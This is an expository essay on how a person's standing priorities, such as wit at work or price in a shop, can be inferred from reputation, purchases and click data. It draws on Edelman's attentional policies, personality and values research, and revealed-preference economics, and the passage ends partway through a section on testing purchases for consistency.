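# Inferring a Person's Priorities from Reputation, Purchases and Clicks

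## What a standing priority is and which records might show it

A standing priority is a consideration that a person regularly looks for and gives weight to in a recurring kind of situation, such as wit in conversation or price in a shop. Other people cannot observe a priority directly and can only estimate it from evidence such as a reputation, a purchase history, or a log of searches and clicks. Psychologists, economists, marketers and the builders of recommender systems all make such estimates, using different methods and for different purposes.

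Suppose a woman's colleagues think she is the wittiest person in the office, and her supermarket receipts show the cheapest brand of almost everything. Her reputation is good evidence that she makes funny remarks at work, but weaker evidence that she looks for funny things to say, since some people are funny without trying. The receipts establish that she paid low prices, but not why. She may compare the labels in every aisle, have little money this year, or live beside a discount shop that stocks one brand of each thing. Neither record shows where her attention went before she spoke or paid, which an observer would need to know to tell what she looks for.

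### Edelman's attentional policies

Economists call the ranking of options that a person's choices imply a revealed preference, and many treat it as a measure of what benefits the person. Joe Edelman's draft paper *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021) objects that revealed preference takes the options as given. In his example, he makes a witty remark among colleagues, choosing it over his second-best quip or silence. He had those options because he had earlier put his attention into finding witty things to say, trying out phrases in his head and looking for funny ways to recast situations. Edelman calls a settled habit of attending to one thing in a given context an attentional policy, and he thinks the earlier choice to look for witty remarks reveals more about him than the later choice to make this one.

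Attentional policies are more specific than the words people use for them. "Honesty" might mean attending to one's own feelings about each topic and letting them show, or watching for false impressions in the listener and preventing them. Policies also compete for limited attention, so a speaker looking for a quip has less left for precision or tact. Edelman takes this loss of attention to other things as a sign that a policy reflects a real trade-off and is more than a professed ideal.

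Researchers have seldom studied how people come up with options before choosing among them. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), whose work Edelman draws on, pointed out in *The Origins of Options* that a person entering a restaurant could sing, nap on the floor or rob the place, but considers almost none of these possibilities. Goals, surroundings, memory and culture narrow them to a few. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, complained that most experiments give participants a ready-made list of options, and a conference abstract, *Options as mentalia* (2026), still describes philosophical work on the question as scarce.

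*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, reports experiments that bear on Edelman's claim. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and must avoid food that was moist, chewy or seedy. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the diet. General liking predicted which dishes came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). The final choice depended on suitability, and general liking had no clear effect on it.

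So the eater's lasting likes shaped which dishes made the list, and the choice among those dishes reflected the dentist's orders. The chosen dish still gave some information about lasting likes, because most dishes on the list were well liked. The researchers had designed the task to separate the two kinds of value. They expect the two to agree in most everyday decisions, which would make a final choice more informative than it was here.

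Morris and colleagues also explain the early stage differently from Edelman, who holds that people adopt attentional policies, much as they make plans. They propose that the mind stores a rough average of how well each option has turned out before, and that options with high averages come to mind first, even when the average is irrelevant. In one task, participants learned point values for the twelve months, then had to name a month whose third letter falls late in the alphabet. Months that had earned more points came to mind somewhat more often, though the points no longer counted. The experiments support Edelman's view that what happens before the pick is important, but a habit formed by past rewards would produce the same results without anyone having adopted a policy.

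Edelman relies on interviews for evidence of a person's policies. He would ask her which situations recur in her life and what she attends to most in each, and then check her answers. Someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable with friends should be able to list several recent ones, including some she passed up. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, does not try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger.

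Edelman discusses reputations and shopping data only in a footnote, where he suggests that a person widely admired for wit "likely" has an attentional policy about it, and that shopping by price or by quality "may show up in purchase or click data". He mentions the philosophers Isaac Levi and Ruth Chang as possible guides, but he gives no procedure for either inference and tests neither. In his conclusion he leaves inference from other data to future research, and the appendix has the words "to be done" in place of a sample interview.

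Later work continued to use interviews. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot question a representative sample of 500 Americans about what they attend to when they choose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes attentional policies in a family of structured models of value, a family it describes as "still mostly theoretical". Anyone who wants to act on the footnote has to borrow methods from personality psychology, econometrics and research on web search.

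### What counts as a standing priority

A person has a standing priority when, across repeated occasions of the same kind, she both looks for a consideration and gives it weight. Because she looks for it, options that have it are more likely to occur to her or catch her eye. Because she gives it weight, she is more likely to pick one that has it from among the options she has noticed. A shopper who reads price labels out of curiosity and then ignores them looks for price but gives it no weight. Manners carry weight for a diner who would walk out over a rude waiter, but she doesn't look for them if she never thinks about them when choosing where to eat. Unlike Edelman's policies, a standing priority need not be something the person decided to adopt.

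A standing priority is easy to confuse with a one-off preference, which ranks the options on a single occasion. Buying the cheapest kettle on the shelf implies nothing about the next purchase. A student who buys the cheapest of everything for one lean year, and stops when she starts earning a salary, is harder to classify. She does have a standing priority, though a short-lived one, because during that year she checks prices on every trip and chooses by them.

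A taste is a liking, and people can act on a liking without searching for anything. Smaldino and Richerson describe a regular customer who orders the usual breakfast without opening the menu. A record of those orders would look like evidence of a firm priority, but the customer is no longer looking for anything. If the kitchen ran out of his usual breakfast and he searched the menu for something just as filling, that would be better evidence of a priority than years of identical orders.

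A goal is an outcome, and a person can be finished with it. In a separate essay, Edelman gives the difficult example of a cyclist who likes to notice her sensations as she rides and sets a goal of noticing them on every ride this week. During that week, the goal and the priority direct her attention in the same way. We can't tell until the following week whether she still notices them without a goal to meet.

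Skill affects reputations more than it affects purchases or clicks. Humour researchers already ask about skill and importance separately. In *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?*, 121 Canadian and 121 Chinese undergraduates rated how important humour was to them and how humorous they were on separate ten-point scales. A humour questionnaire used in *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* includes the item "I don't have to work very hard at making other people laugh". Somebody who agrees strongly may be skilled at humour and known for it without making it a priority. Reputation also won't identify an earnest colleague who makes humour a priority but whose jokes always fail.

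Personality traits are even closer to standing priorities. Edelman suspects that attentional policies account for much of what people call personality, such as whether someone is cautious or bold when making friends. A trait usually means a broad tendency that shows in many settings. If a man is cautious with new friends and also with money, roads and food, the trait explains more than any single priority does. But the trait may work by making him look for danger in each of those settings, in which case he has both the trait and a standing priority in each. Traits and standing priorities differ in breadth, so a record from one setting is not enough to distinguish them.

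The word "value" needs the most care because much survey research uses it in a technical sense defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz's original theory has ten of them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement share a motive and opposites such as power and universalism conflict. In 2012, he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz (2022) explains that people rank their values, and that the ranking guides what they do when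 an act serves some values at the expense of others. They are seldom aware of this in everyday decisions.

Price is not one of the values on Schwartz's circle. A shopper might seek low prices for security, to have more to spend on her children (benevolence), or to hold on to wealth, which Schwartz places under power. A priority can serve any of several values, each of which can also lead to many other priorities.

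Honesty is harder to classify because the word can name either a general value or a standing priority. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) cites honesty as a value that may be relevant at work, at school, in politics and with friends or strangers. A woman who looks for chances to be frank with friends, but never does so at work, has a standing priority about honesty with friends, though she could rank high or low on a general scale of values. The difference between values and standing priorities is less sharp when psychologists separate value traits, which are lasting abstract goals, from value states, in which a situation makes a goal active. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* uses that distinction to explain how a value can span all situations but influence action only in some. It may be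 impossible to tell an active value from a standing priority on a single occasion.

### Three kinds of record

Other people build a person's reputation from the episodes they happened to witness and thought worth repeating. The quip that the woman in the office considered but didn't make doesn't become part of her reputation, although Edelman would consider it first-rate evidence. Her colleagues call her "witty" without specifying a situation, so the word seems to apply to her whole life, even though they may never have seen her at home or with her father.

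A shop records purchases when it takes payment, and the customer cannot easily embellish that record. Edelman grants that choice data have the real strength of showing the priorities people act on, in a form that others can verify. But a receipt does not list the other brands on offer or the jar the customer picked up and put back, and it does not show that she was shopping for a neighbour or why she chose what she did. Edelman and colleagues object that choice data mix values with impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads. A person who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same in such data whether ambition or outside pressure is responsible. A purchase history may include thousands of grocery items, but it contains nothing about conversation and little about how the same person chooses a doctor.

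A website's software produces browsing logs, and the site's operator decides what visitors see and what the software stores. Yet a log can preserve some of the search before the choice, including the words a visitor typed, clicks on the button that sorts by price, and the pages the visitor opened and left. It comes closest of the three records to Edelman's t0. It omits whatever the visitor took in without clicking and everything the site never displayed. It often covers only one site, and a household may share the account.

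These differences limit how far an observer can use one record to check another. The woman's reputation concerns wit at work and her receipts concern price in a supermarket, so an observer can't use either to confirm or correct a conclusion drawn from the other. The observer would need two records of the same priority in the same kind of situation.

### Terms for weighing the evidence

**Likelihood ratio.** This number expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. For a standing priority it is

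P(record | the person has the priority) ÷ P(record | the person lacks it),

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of people who look for wit at work gain a reputation for it, and that 10 per cent of those who do not look for it gain one anyway. The ratio is 6. To use it, multiply the odds held beforehand. If one colleague in five looks for wit, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of shoppers who look for low prices have receipts full of cheap brands, and so do 50 per cent of other shoppers. That ratio is only 1.6, and it moves the same starting odds to a probability of about 29 per cent. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the record seems.

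**Correlation.** A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. *Personality Traits, Personal Values, and Life Satisfaction among Polish Nurses* applies the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, under which values from 0.1 are small, from 0.3 medium and from 0.5 large. In one of Morris and colleagues' food experiments, how often people ate a dish correlated at 0.58 with how much they liked it. *Personality traits and personal values*, which pooled 60 studies, found consistent but mostly not large correlations between traits and Schwartz's values, and concluded that traits and values are distinct. The correlation between a person's self-rating and other people's ratings of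 that person is called self–other agreement.

**Reliability.** A reliable measure gives consistent results. One check is to repeat it some weeks later and correlate the two sets of scores. *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* reports a figure of 0.85 for a cheerfulness scale and 0.49 for a moral identity scale. The lower figure need not mean the questionnaire is bad; the people who devised it argued that moral identity itself varies over time. Another check is whether the items on one scale agree with each other, and a verbal humour scale in *Who Laughs, and Who Doesn't?* scores 0.86. Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If it were the only reason two measures had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.49, the highest expected correlation between them would be the square root of 0.85 × 0.49, or about 0.65, even if the things they measured were perfectly correlated.

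**Validity** is the degree to which a measure captures what its users intend it to capture. *The Experience of Failed Humor* used a scale of people's confidence in their own humour, partly because earlier laboratory work had found that people who score higher on it tend to have their humour rated more highly by peers. That finding supports using the scale to measure ability, but does little to support using it to measure how much someone looks for wit. A reliable questionnaire or a unanimous reputation can also capture something other than what its users intend.

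A quantity is **identified** when the data, together with stated assumptions, fit only one value of it. If the cheapest coffee in a shop always sits at eye level, you couldn't tell from the shop's receipts, however many you had, whether a shopper looks for low prices or takes whatever is in front of her. Receipts from a week with the cheap coffee on the bottom shelf would help. Morris and colleagues had a similar problem in their food experiments. They could not calculate the exact probability that a given dish would come to mind, because they had no list of the dishes each person might have thought of but didn't. They therefore added assumptions and worked with a quantity proportional to that probability. In the experiments with months, they knew all twelve options and could count directly which ones each participant had considered.

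## Reputation and admired traits as evidence

Social attestation is anything that other people say or show about someone, such as a reputation, a recommendation or open admiration. In his footnote, Edelman infers from wide admiration for a person's wit that she probably looks for witty things to say. The full argument has four premises.

1. Her admirers have heard enough of her remarks to judge, and they are responding to those remarks.
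2. She makes witty remarks more often than other people do in the same company.
3. She makes them more often because she looks for them.
4. She still looks for them, and does so regularly in that kind of situation.

Any of these can be false. One good line at a leaving party, retold for years, can give a person a reputation for wit among people who never heard her say anything else. A team that laughs easily may think her witty for jokes that another team wouldn't find funny. Colleagues may also go on calling her witty long after she has lost interest in being funny. The claim that she is funny because she looks for wit has the weakest support, since her colleagues hear her remarks but don't see her looking for them.

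### The natural and the striver

A woman may be funny without trying. Comic phrasings occur to her while she is thinking about the budget, and she says them aloud. Her colleagues are right about how funny she is, but it would be wrong to conclude that she looks for wit. Real cases are harder to judge, because someone who spent her school years hunting for the funny angle may now look for it without noticing. Edelman's point about trade-offs helps here. If she misses half of a question because she is hunting for a quip, she is giving attention to wit, but if she jokes and still catches every word, she may not be.

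The opposite case is the earnest man whose jokes always fail. He has no reputation for wit, but his colleagues may still know that he keeps looking for jokes to make. If they complain that he is always trying to be funny, they are describing where his attention goes, which is better evidence of his priority than praise for his jokes would be. Anyone collecting reports about a person should therefore ask both what she tries to do and what she is good at.

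The invented figures, in which a reputation for wit raised the probability that someone looks for wit from 20 to 60 per cent, also show how often each mistake would occur. In an office of 100 where 20 people look for wit, 12 of them (60 per cent) earn the reputation, and so do 8 of the other 80 (10 per cent). The remaining 8 who look for wit are among the 80 people in the office without the reputation. Lacking the reputation therefore lowers the probability from 20 to 10 per cent, which is far from ruling out that someone looks for wit.

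Knowing whether someone has a natural gift makes a large difference to what an observer can infer from their reputation. Suppose one person in five is naturally quick, whether or not they look for wit. Among quick people, 90 per cent of those who look for wit earn a reputation for it, and so do 40 per cent of the others. Among everyone else, the figures are 52.5 and 2.5 per cent. (Averaged over the office, these give the same 60 and 10 per cent as before.) For a quick person, the likelihood ratio is only 2.25, and a reputation for wit raises the probability that they look for wit from 20 per cent to 36. For a person without the gift, the ratio is 21, and the probability rises to 84 per cent.

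### When a second opinion counts

Suppose a second colleague also says that the woman is witty. If he formed his opinion independently, his report multiplies the odds by 6 again, from 6:4 to 36:4, and the probability that she looks for wit rises from 60 to 90 per cent. But if he has never heard her joke and is repeating what the first colleague told him, he would have said the same thing whether or not she looks for wit, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 60 per cent. Many real witnesses fall in between. If there is an even chance that he is only repeating the first report, the probability rises to about 69 per cent.

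Two colleagues' opinions can be correlated even if the colleagues have never spoken to each other. For each opinion to multiply the odds by 6, one must give no further clue to the other once we know whether she looks for wit. Natural quickness breaks that condition because it would impress both colleagues. With the figures above for quick people and everyone else, two separate judgments bring the probability to about 75 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent we would get by multiplying the odds by 6 twice.

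Shared stereotypes can also produce agreement. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled research from 263 separate samples, covering 44,178 people whom others had rated. When strangers had watched the same person in the same few situations, their ratings of that person's openness to experience correlated at r = 0.30 with one another but at only 0.12 with the person's own ratings. For emotional stability, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.08. Connelly and Ones think the strangers agreed partly because they had seen the same behaviour and partly because they held the same stereotypes.

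Averaging several people's ratings removes the quirks that belong to only one of them. If any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

Connelly and Ones found that when two relatives or two friends rated the same person's extraversion, the easiest trait to judge, their ratings correlated at about 0.45. At that level, averaging five raters gives a reliability of 0.80. At a more typical correlation of 0.30, it takes ten raters to reach the same reliability. The formula behind these figures counts any agreement among the raters as information about the person. If all ten believe the same false office story, their average will be wrong despite its high reliability.

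### How accurately people judge one another

A reputation for wit reflects both ability and priorities, but researchers can ask informants about priorities alone. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) did this with Schwartz's values in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*. Dobewall's dissertation, *Human values and subjective well-being* (2013), describes the design. Two Estonian samples of about 100 people each rated their own values and personality, and informants who knew them well answered the same questionnaires about them. One item describes someone who considers creativity important, and the informant rates how much the participant resembles that person, so an informant can answer "very much" without thinking the participant is talented.

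The median self–other agreement was 0.47 for four broad groups of Schwartz's values, 0.50 for six value factors from an Estonian questionnaire, and 0.51 for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). When Dobewall and colleagues corrected for measurement error, all three medians rose above 0.65. They concluded that people can judge the values of those they know well "with remarkable accuracy".

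An observer who has only one friend's answers has to use the uncorrected figures, and a correlation of 0.47 accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in how people rate themselves. The comparison also depends on self-ratings being a fair standard. If a woman often tells her friends how much she values independence, a friend's answers may just repeat her own opinion of herself. Still, these results are the closest thing to a direct test of whether outsiders can tell what matters to someone, and the agreement is clearly better than chance. They concern values that span a whole life, which should be easier for a friend to summarise than what someone looks for in meetings.

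Accuracy depends heavily on who is judging. Connelly and Ones compared self-ratings with the ratings of a single other person, sorted by that person's relationship to the one being judged:

| Rater | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Friend | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Person sharing accommodation | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
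| Work colleague | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Casual acquaintance | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Stranger | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Colleagues may see each other every working day, yet they judged extraversion barely more accurately than strangers did. Connelly and Ones concluded that closeness improves accuracy far more than frequent contact does. This is a reason for caution about office reputations, although the figures for colleagues come from only 6 to 11 samples per trait and are less certain than those for friends and relatives.

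Connelly and Ones use the psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model to explain why some traits are easier to judge than others. For an observer to judge a trait accurately, the person has to do something relevant to it where the observer can perceive it, and the observer has to notice the behaviour and interpret it correctly. Extraversion is easier to judge because extraverts talk and laugh in front of other people. Emotional stability is harder because much of it consists of private feelings. Agreeableness is difficult for a different reason, which is that people care about appearing agreeable and hide behaviour that would count against them.

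Wit, like extraversion, is easy for other people to observe. Searching for something witty to say is harder to observe, like emotional stability, because it happens in the speaker's head. Closeness helped most in judging traits that are hard to observe. Strangers' ratings of emotional stability correlated with self-ratings at 0.08, while relatives' ratings correlated at 0.43. A husband who hears his wife try out a joke in the car therefore probably knows more about her search for wit than the colleagues who laugh at the joke later.

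Outsiders' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and added information that self-ratings lacked. But grades and performance are results, and a person can get good results with or without making them a priority, so this advantage may not carry over to judgements of what someone looks for.

Moral traits are harder to judge than the Big Five. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (2014), Helzer, Furr and colleagues gathered ratings of 173 students and local residents from 493 friends, relatives and acquaintances they had nominated. Participants and these informants answered the same 41 items on honesty, fairness, compassion, temperance and two broader moral scales. For overall moral character, self-ratings correlated with informants' ratings at 0.36, and two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.24.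 Self–other agreement ranged from 0.15 for compassion to 0.42 for temperance. Informants hardly agreed with one another on honesty (0.09), although the honesty scale was also the least reliable in self-ratings. Agreement tended to be higher on items that people could judge from outward behaviour and lower on the most socially desirable ones.

Admiration can also produce a halo effect, in which a good general opinion of someone raises ratings of everything about her. Colleagues who are fond of a woman may find her funnier than a stranger would. Helzer and colleagues asked informants how much they liked the person and enjoyed their company, then controlled statistically for liking. The correlations barely changed. This is good evidence that shared fondness did not create the agreement, but weaker evidence that fondness did not affect the ratings, because a halo can distort each informant's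 opinion by a different amount without making them agree more. Because participants chose their own informants, few informants can have disliked them.

### What only one side can see

Correlations of this size leave most of each side's opinion unexplained. The psychologists Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed a way to divide it up in 2016, which they called the Trait–Reputation–Identity model. In its simplest form,

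informant's rating = trait + reputation + private opinion and error
self-rating = trait + identity + error.

The trait component is what the person and the informants agree on. Reputation is the view of the person that informants share but she does not, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Identity is her consistent view of herself that nobody else shares.

As an invented example, suppose that informants' ratings correlate with one another at 0.40 and with self-ratings at 0.30. If the trait affects both kinds of rating equally, it accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in an informant's ratings. Reputation accounts for another 10 per cent, which is the extra agreement among informants. The remaining 60 per cent is that informant's private opinion, plus error. For the self-ratings, researchers need several questions on each trait to separate identity, which is consistent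 across answers, from error such as a careless answer.

Helzer and colleagues' results do not fit this simple version. Their informants agreed with the person (0.36) more than they agreed with one another (0.24), so subtracting would give reputation a negative share. The figures make sense only if the trait affects self-ratings more strongly than it affects informants' ratings. Researchers who use the model therefore estimate those strengths from the data instead of assuming they are equal.

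*A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance* applied the model to 422 cadets at a South Korean military institute. It connects reputation with how people characteristically adapt their behaviour to situations, and identity with inner aspects of personality that they never express. On that reading, the man who strives for wit and fails belongs under identity, since only he knows how hard he is trying. The woman who is funny without trying belongs under reputation if she has never thought of herself as funny. When she and her colleagues agree that she is funny, the trait component grows, but they still agree only that she is funny. To learn whether she strives for wit, a researcher would have to ask both her and her colleagues.

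Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, applied an extended version of the model to moral character, with 458 participants in two samples. These moral impressions were mostly idiosyncratic, and general positivity strongly influenced them. This is compatible with Helzer and colleagues' test for halo effects, since positivity can shape every impression without making the impressions agree.

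After controlling for positivity, Pringle and colleagues found that the three components were mostly associated with different outcomes. People seen as having good character both by themselves and by others were more respected and donated more in a laboratory game. People who saw themselves as more moral than others saw them endorsed various moral principles more strongly. Those with a better moral reputation than self-image placed less value on loyalty. The donations are the most useful result for inferring priorities from reputation, because they measure behaviour directly rather than through a rater's opinion. The strong principles of people high in moral identity are more ambiguous, since they could be sincere priorities that outsiders fail to notice or part of a flattering self-portrait.

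### Different company, different conduct

A person may show different priorities to her colleagues and to her family. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) measured such differences in private messages. Eighteen people, mostly young adults, supplied 79 chat logs, each from one relationship or group. Software split the logs into conversations at gaps of more than two hours. A language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, or recorded no evidence. For each relationship, the researchers averaged the ratings from 70 per cent of the conversations into a profile. They then matched each remaining conversation to whichever of the participant's profiles it most resembled.

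The match was correct 36.8 per cent of the time, against 23.0 per cent by chance, and 16 of the 18 participants scored above their own chance level. Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a given value towards one contact than another. Their non-neutral answers agreed with the software's results about which contact received more 71.2 per cent of the time. Koo and colleagues chose these questions from the largest differences the software found, so agreement on subtler differences might be lower.

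These results support caution about assuming that a person's reputation in one relationship holds in another, but they do not establish that people have different priorities in each. Messages to an academic adviser are mostly about work, so a student will express a desire for achievement more often there than with friends, even if she wants it equally in both relationships. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations were also matched to the wrong relationship, so a single conversation usually reveals little about whom it was with.

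Some philosophers, the best known of whom are Gilbert Harman and John Doris, draw a more radical conclusion from variation of this kind. These situationists, as they are called, argue that behaviour depends so much on passing circumstances that we have no good reason to credit people with lasting moral character. Helzer and colleagues quote Doris's summary: "To put things crudely, people typically lack character." The situationists cite experiments in which small changes in circumstances altered how people behaved. They also cite a 1928 study of schoolchildren, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that cheating on a test only modestly predicted cheating at a game.

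This argument targets a demanding idea of character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* explains that philosophers usually expect a virtue to be consistent across a wide range of conditions. Someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers would not count as honest. A standing priority does not need this consistency, because it applies to one recurring kind of situation. Doris himself accepts narrow traits tied to particular circumstances, so even a convinced situationist could believe in most standing priorities.

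The objection is more serious for the inference from reputation. Colleagues usually see a person in the same few settings, so they may credit her with something the setting produced. If she eats lunch with three people who keep setting up jokes for her, anyone in her place might get a reputation for wit. Asking more people at that table would not correct the mistake, because they have all seen her under the same conditions. A better test is to compare her with the others at the table, or to ask people who know her from somewhere else.

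Helzer and colleagues reply to the situationists that a powerful situation and lasting differences between people can exist together. Everybody may be less honest when cheating is easy, while some remain more honest than others. They take agreement among raters as evidence of such differences, since each rater sees the person in partly different settings. Their own samples support this unevenly. Local residents' informants agreed about overall moral character at 0.36, but students' informants agreed at only 0.08, even though the researchers encouraged the students to choose people from home, college and family. Both subsamples were small, and the researchers offer the comparison only as a rough check.

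William Fleeson, one of the paper's authors, developed another reply based on behaviour averaged over many occasions. In his earlier research, participants reported several times a day how they were acting at that moment. The same person might be talkative at noon and silent at three, much as a situationist would expect. But when Fleeson averaged each person's reports, the averages differed consistently between people and changed little from week to week.

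The formula for averaging raters shows how both findings can be true. Suppose people's wittiness on one occasion correlates at only 0.2 with their wittiness on another, so that a single occasion is a poor guide to the next. The average of 20 occasions would still correlate at about 0.83 with the average of 20 more. A friend of many years judges from something like that average, whereas a new colleague may be judging from two lunches.

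Averaging doesn't resolve one part of the objection. People spend most weeks in much the same places with much the same company, so a stable average could come from stable surroundings. This hardly matters for predicting whether the woman will be funny at lunch next week, but it matters for finding out whether she looks for wit, because the same average could come from her search or from her friends' good lines.

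Christian Miller takes a position between the situationists and their critics. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* explains that he believes in character traits but argues that most people have neither the traditional virtues nor the traditional vices. He defines traits as dispositions to form certain mental states in relevant situations, which should in turn lead to behaviour. Because this definition includes what happens in a person's mind before she acts, it comes closer to a standing priority than a count of good deeds does, but it also makes a trait harder for witnesses to confirm.

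### What admiration reveals about the admirer

A man who praises a colleague's wit also provides evidence about himself. Psychologists use the term "perceiver effect" for a person's general tendency to see others in a certain way. Wood, Harms and Vazire (2010), in *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests*, measured these tendencies in three groups of students. In one study, 365 first-year students rated up to three randomly chosen neighbours from their dormitory floor on 57 pairs of adjectives. The university had assigned rooms at random, so the students had not chosen their neighbours.

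Students who rated one neighbour as more "funny, amusing" also tended to rate another as funnier, with a correlation of 0.22. The ratings therefore partly reflected how the rater saw people. Students who found their neighbours funny also tended to find them kind, capable and happy, so the tendency had little to do with humour in particular. Wood and colleagues could describe most of the pattern with a single scale from negative to positive views of others, on which a student's ratings of two different neighbours correlated at 0.38. Students with a more positive view of others described themselves as less hostile, and their neighbours liked them slightly more. These rating tendencies were about as stable over a year as personality traits.

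If a man calls his colleague witty, the safest conclusion is that he thinks well of people. A more specific conclusion would need evidence of assumed similarity, the tendency to see in others what one sees in oneself. Across Wood and colleagues' three studies, students' own extraversion barely correlated with how extraverted they thought others were (−0.04 to 0.07). Self-rated agreeableness correlated with seeing others as agreeable (0.19 to 0.29), but agreeable students also rated others higher on most other traits.

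Thielmann, Rau and Locke (2022), in *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, tested whether any assumed similarity remained after they allowed for general positivity. They ran two studies, with 2,287 and 3,563 participants, who each rated ten strangers. The correction reduced assumed similarity considerably, but some remained, mostly on traits closely connected to values. In the first study, these were openness to experience and honesty–humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Even for these traits, the effect was meaningfully large on only one of the two self-report questionnaires.

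One explanation is that people fill gaps in their knowledge of others with what they know about themselves. Thielmann and colleagues object that emotional stability is hard to observe, yet people do not consistently assume that others share theirs. They prefer the explanation that people want others to share their values. Someone who describes strangers as honest may therefore be giving a small clue about how honest she considers herself, but describing them as lively probably doesn't reveal how lively she considers herself. Wit seems more like liveliness than honesty in this respect, though neither study examined it separately.

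In *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics*, Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues found that judgements of character, and of ambiguous traits such as creativity, depend more on the perceiver than judgements based on appearance do. Two people who disagree about whether a man is creative may have different ideas of what creativity is, in which case their disagreement is better evidence about their standards than about him.

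All these studies measure how someone rates people in general, whereas admiring someone means singling them out. A manager who calls everyone on the team funny has shown mainly that he is generous. If he calls them all competent but mentions wit for only one of them, he has shown that he noticed it. The best comparison would have several people describe the same colleague without prompting. If one talks about her jokes and another about how quickly she answers emails, the difference comes from the people describing her or from what each happened to see. Even someone who notices her jokes may give wit no weight when he decides whom to hire or sit with.

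The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives admiration a much larger role. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she proposes that we identify good people by admiring them and work out what virtue is by examining what we admire in them. In her account, admiration is an emotion that presents someone as admirable. It can be mistaken, but she trusts it when it survives careful reflection. She also distinguishes admiration for natural talent from admiration for acquired excellence. We may marvel at a singer's perfect pitch without thinking of imitating it, whereas admiring an acquired excellence tends to make us want to emulate the person.

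The distinction is useful when people admire what they lack. Suppose a timid man admires a colleague for telling their boss unwelcome truths. He has never spoken up in a meeting, so his admiration may not mean that candour is one of his own priorities. If he thinks courage can be learned and is trying to learn it, he may already look for chances to speak, even though he lets most of them pass, and that would be the beginning of a standing priority. If he thinks his colleague's nerve is a gift, he may enjoy watching it without looking for such chances. He might also look for candour only in other people, by choosing frank colleagues to work with. His admiration fits all three possibilities, so an observer would have to find out whether he tries to emulate her, or whom he chooses to work with.

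Admiration is least informative where convention prescribes it. Nearly everyone claims to admire honesty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who look for honesty in their friends say they admire honest people, and 80 per cent of other people do too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, which raises a starting probability of 20 per cent to only about 22. Now suppose that people in an office defer to the boss and think it rude to argue with her. If 30 per cent of those who look for frankness at work openly admire a colleague who argues, and only 5 per cent of the others do, the ratio is 6, which raises the same starting probability to 60 per cent.

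Zagzebski's test of reflection would filter out some conventional admiration. A man who praises modesty because his parents did might find, on reflection, that modest people bore him. He might also find that he agrees with his parents, since a person can adopt a conventional ideal wholeheartedly. But he has to apply the test to himself, and a colleague who hears him praise modesty at a retirement party cannot tell whether he has ever thought about it.

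## Estimating the weight of price and quality from purchases

Unlike praise, a purchase requires giving up something else the money could have bought. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer choice on this sacrifice. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a different one, her choice shows that she prefers the basket she bought. An economist can apply this rule knowing only prices and quantities.

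### Testing purchases for consistency

The rule becomes testable when prices change. Suppose a woman shops two weeks in a row at a shop that sells only coffee and tea.

| | Price of coffee, tea | Packets she buys of coffee, tea | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1, $2 | 1, 2 | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2, $1 | 2, 1 | $5 | $4 |

In week 1 she could have bought two coffees and one tea and had a dollar left to spend. If she always likes having more, she must strictly prefer the one coffee and two teas she chose. Her purchase in week 2 implies the reverse, so no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

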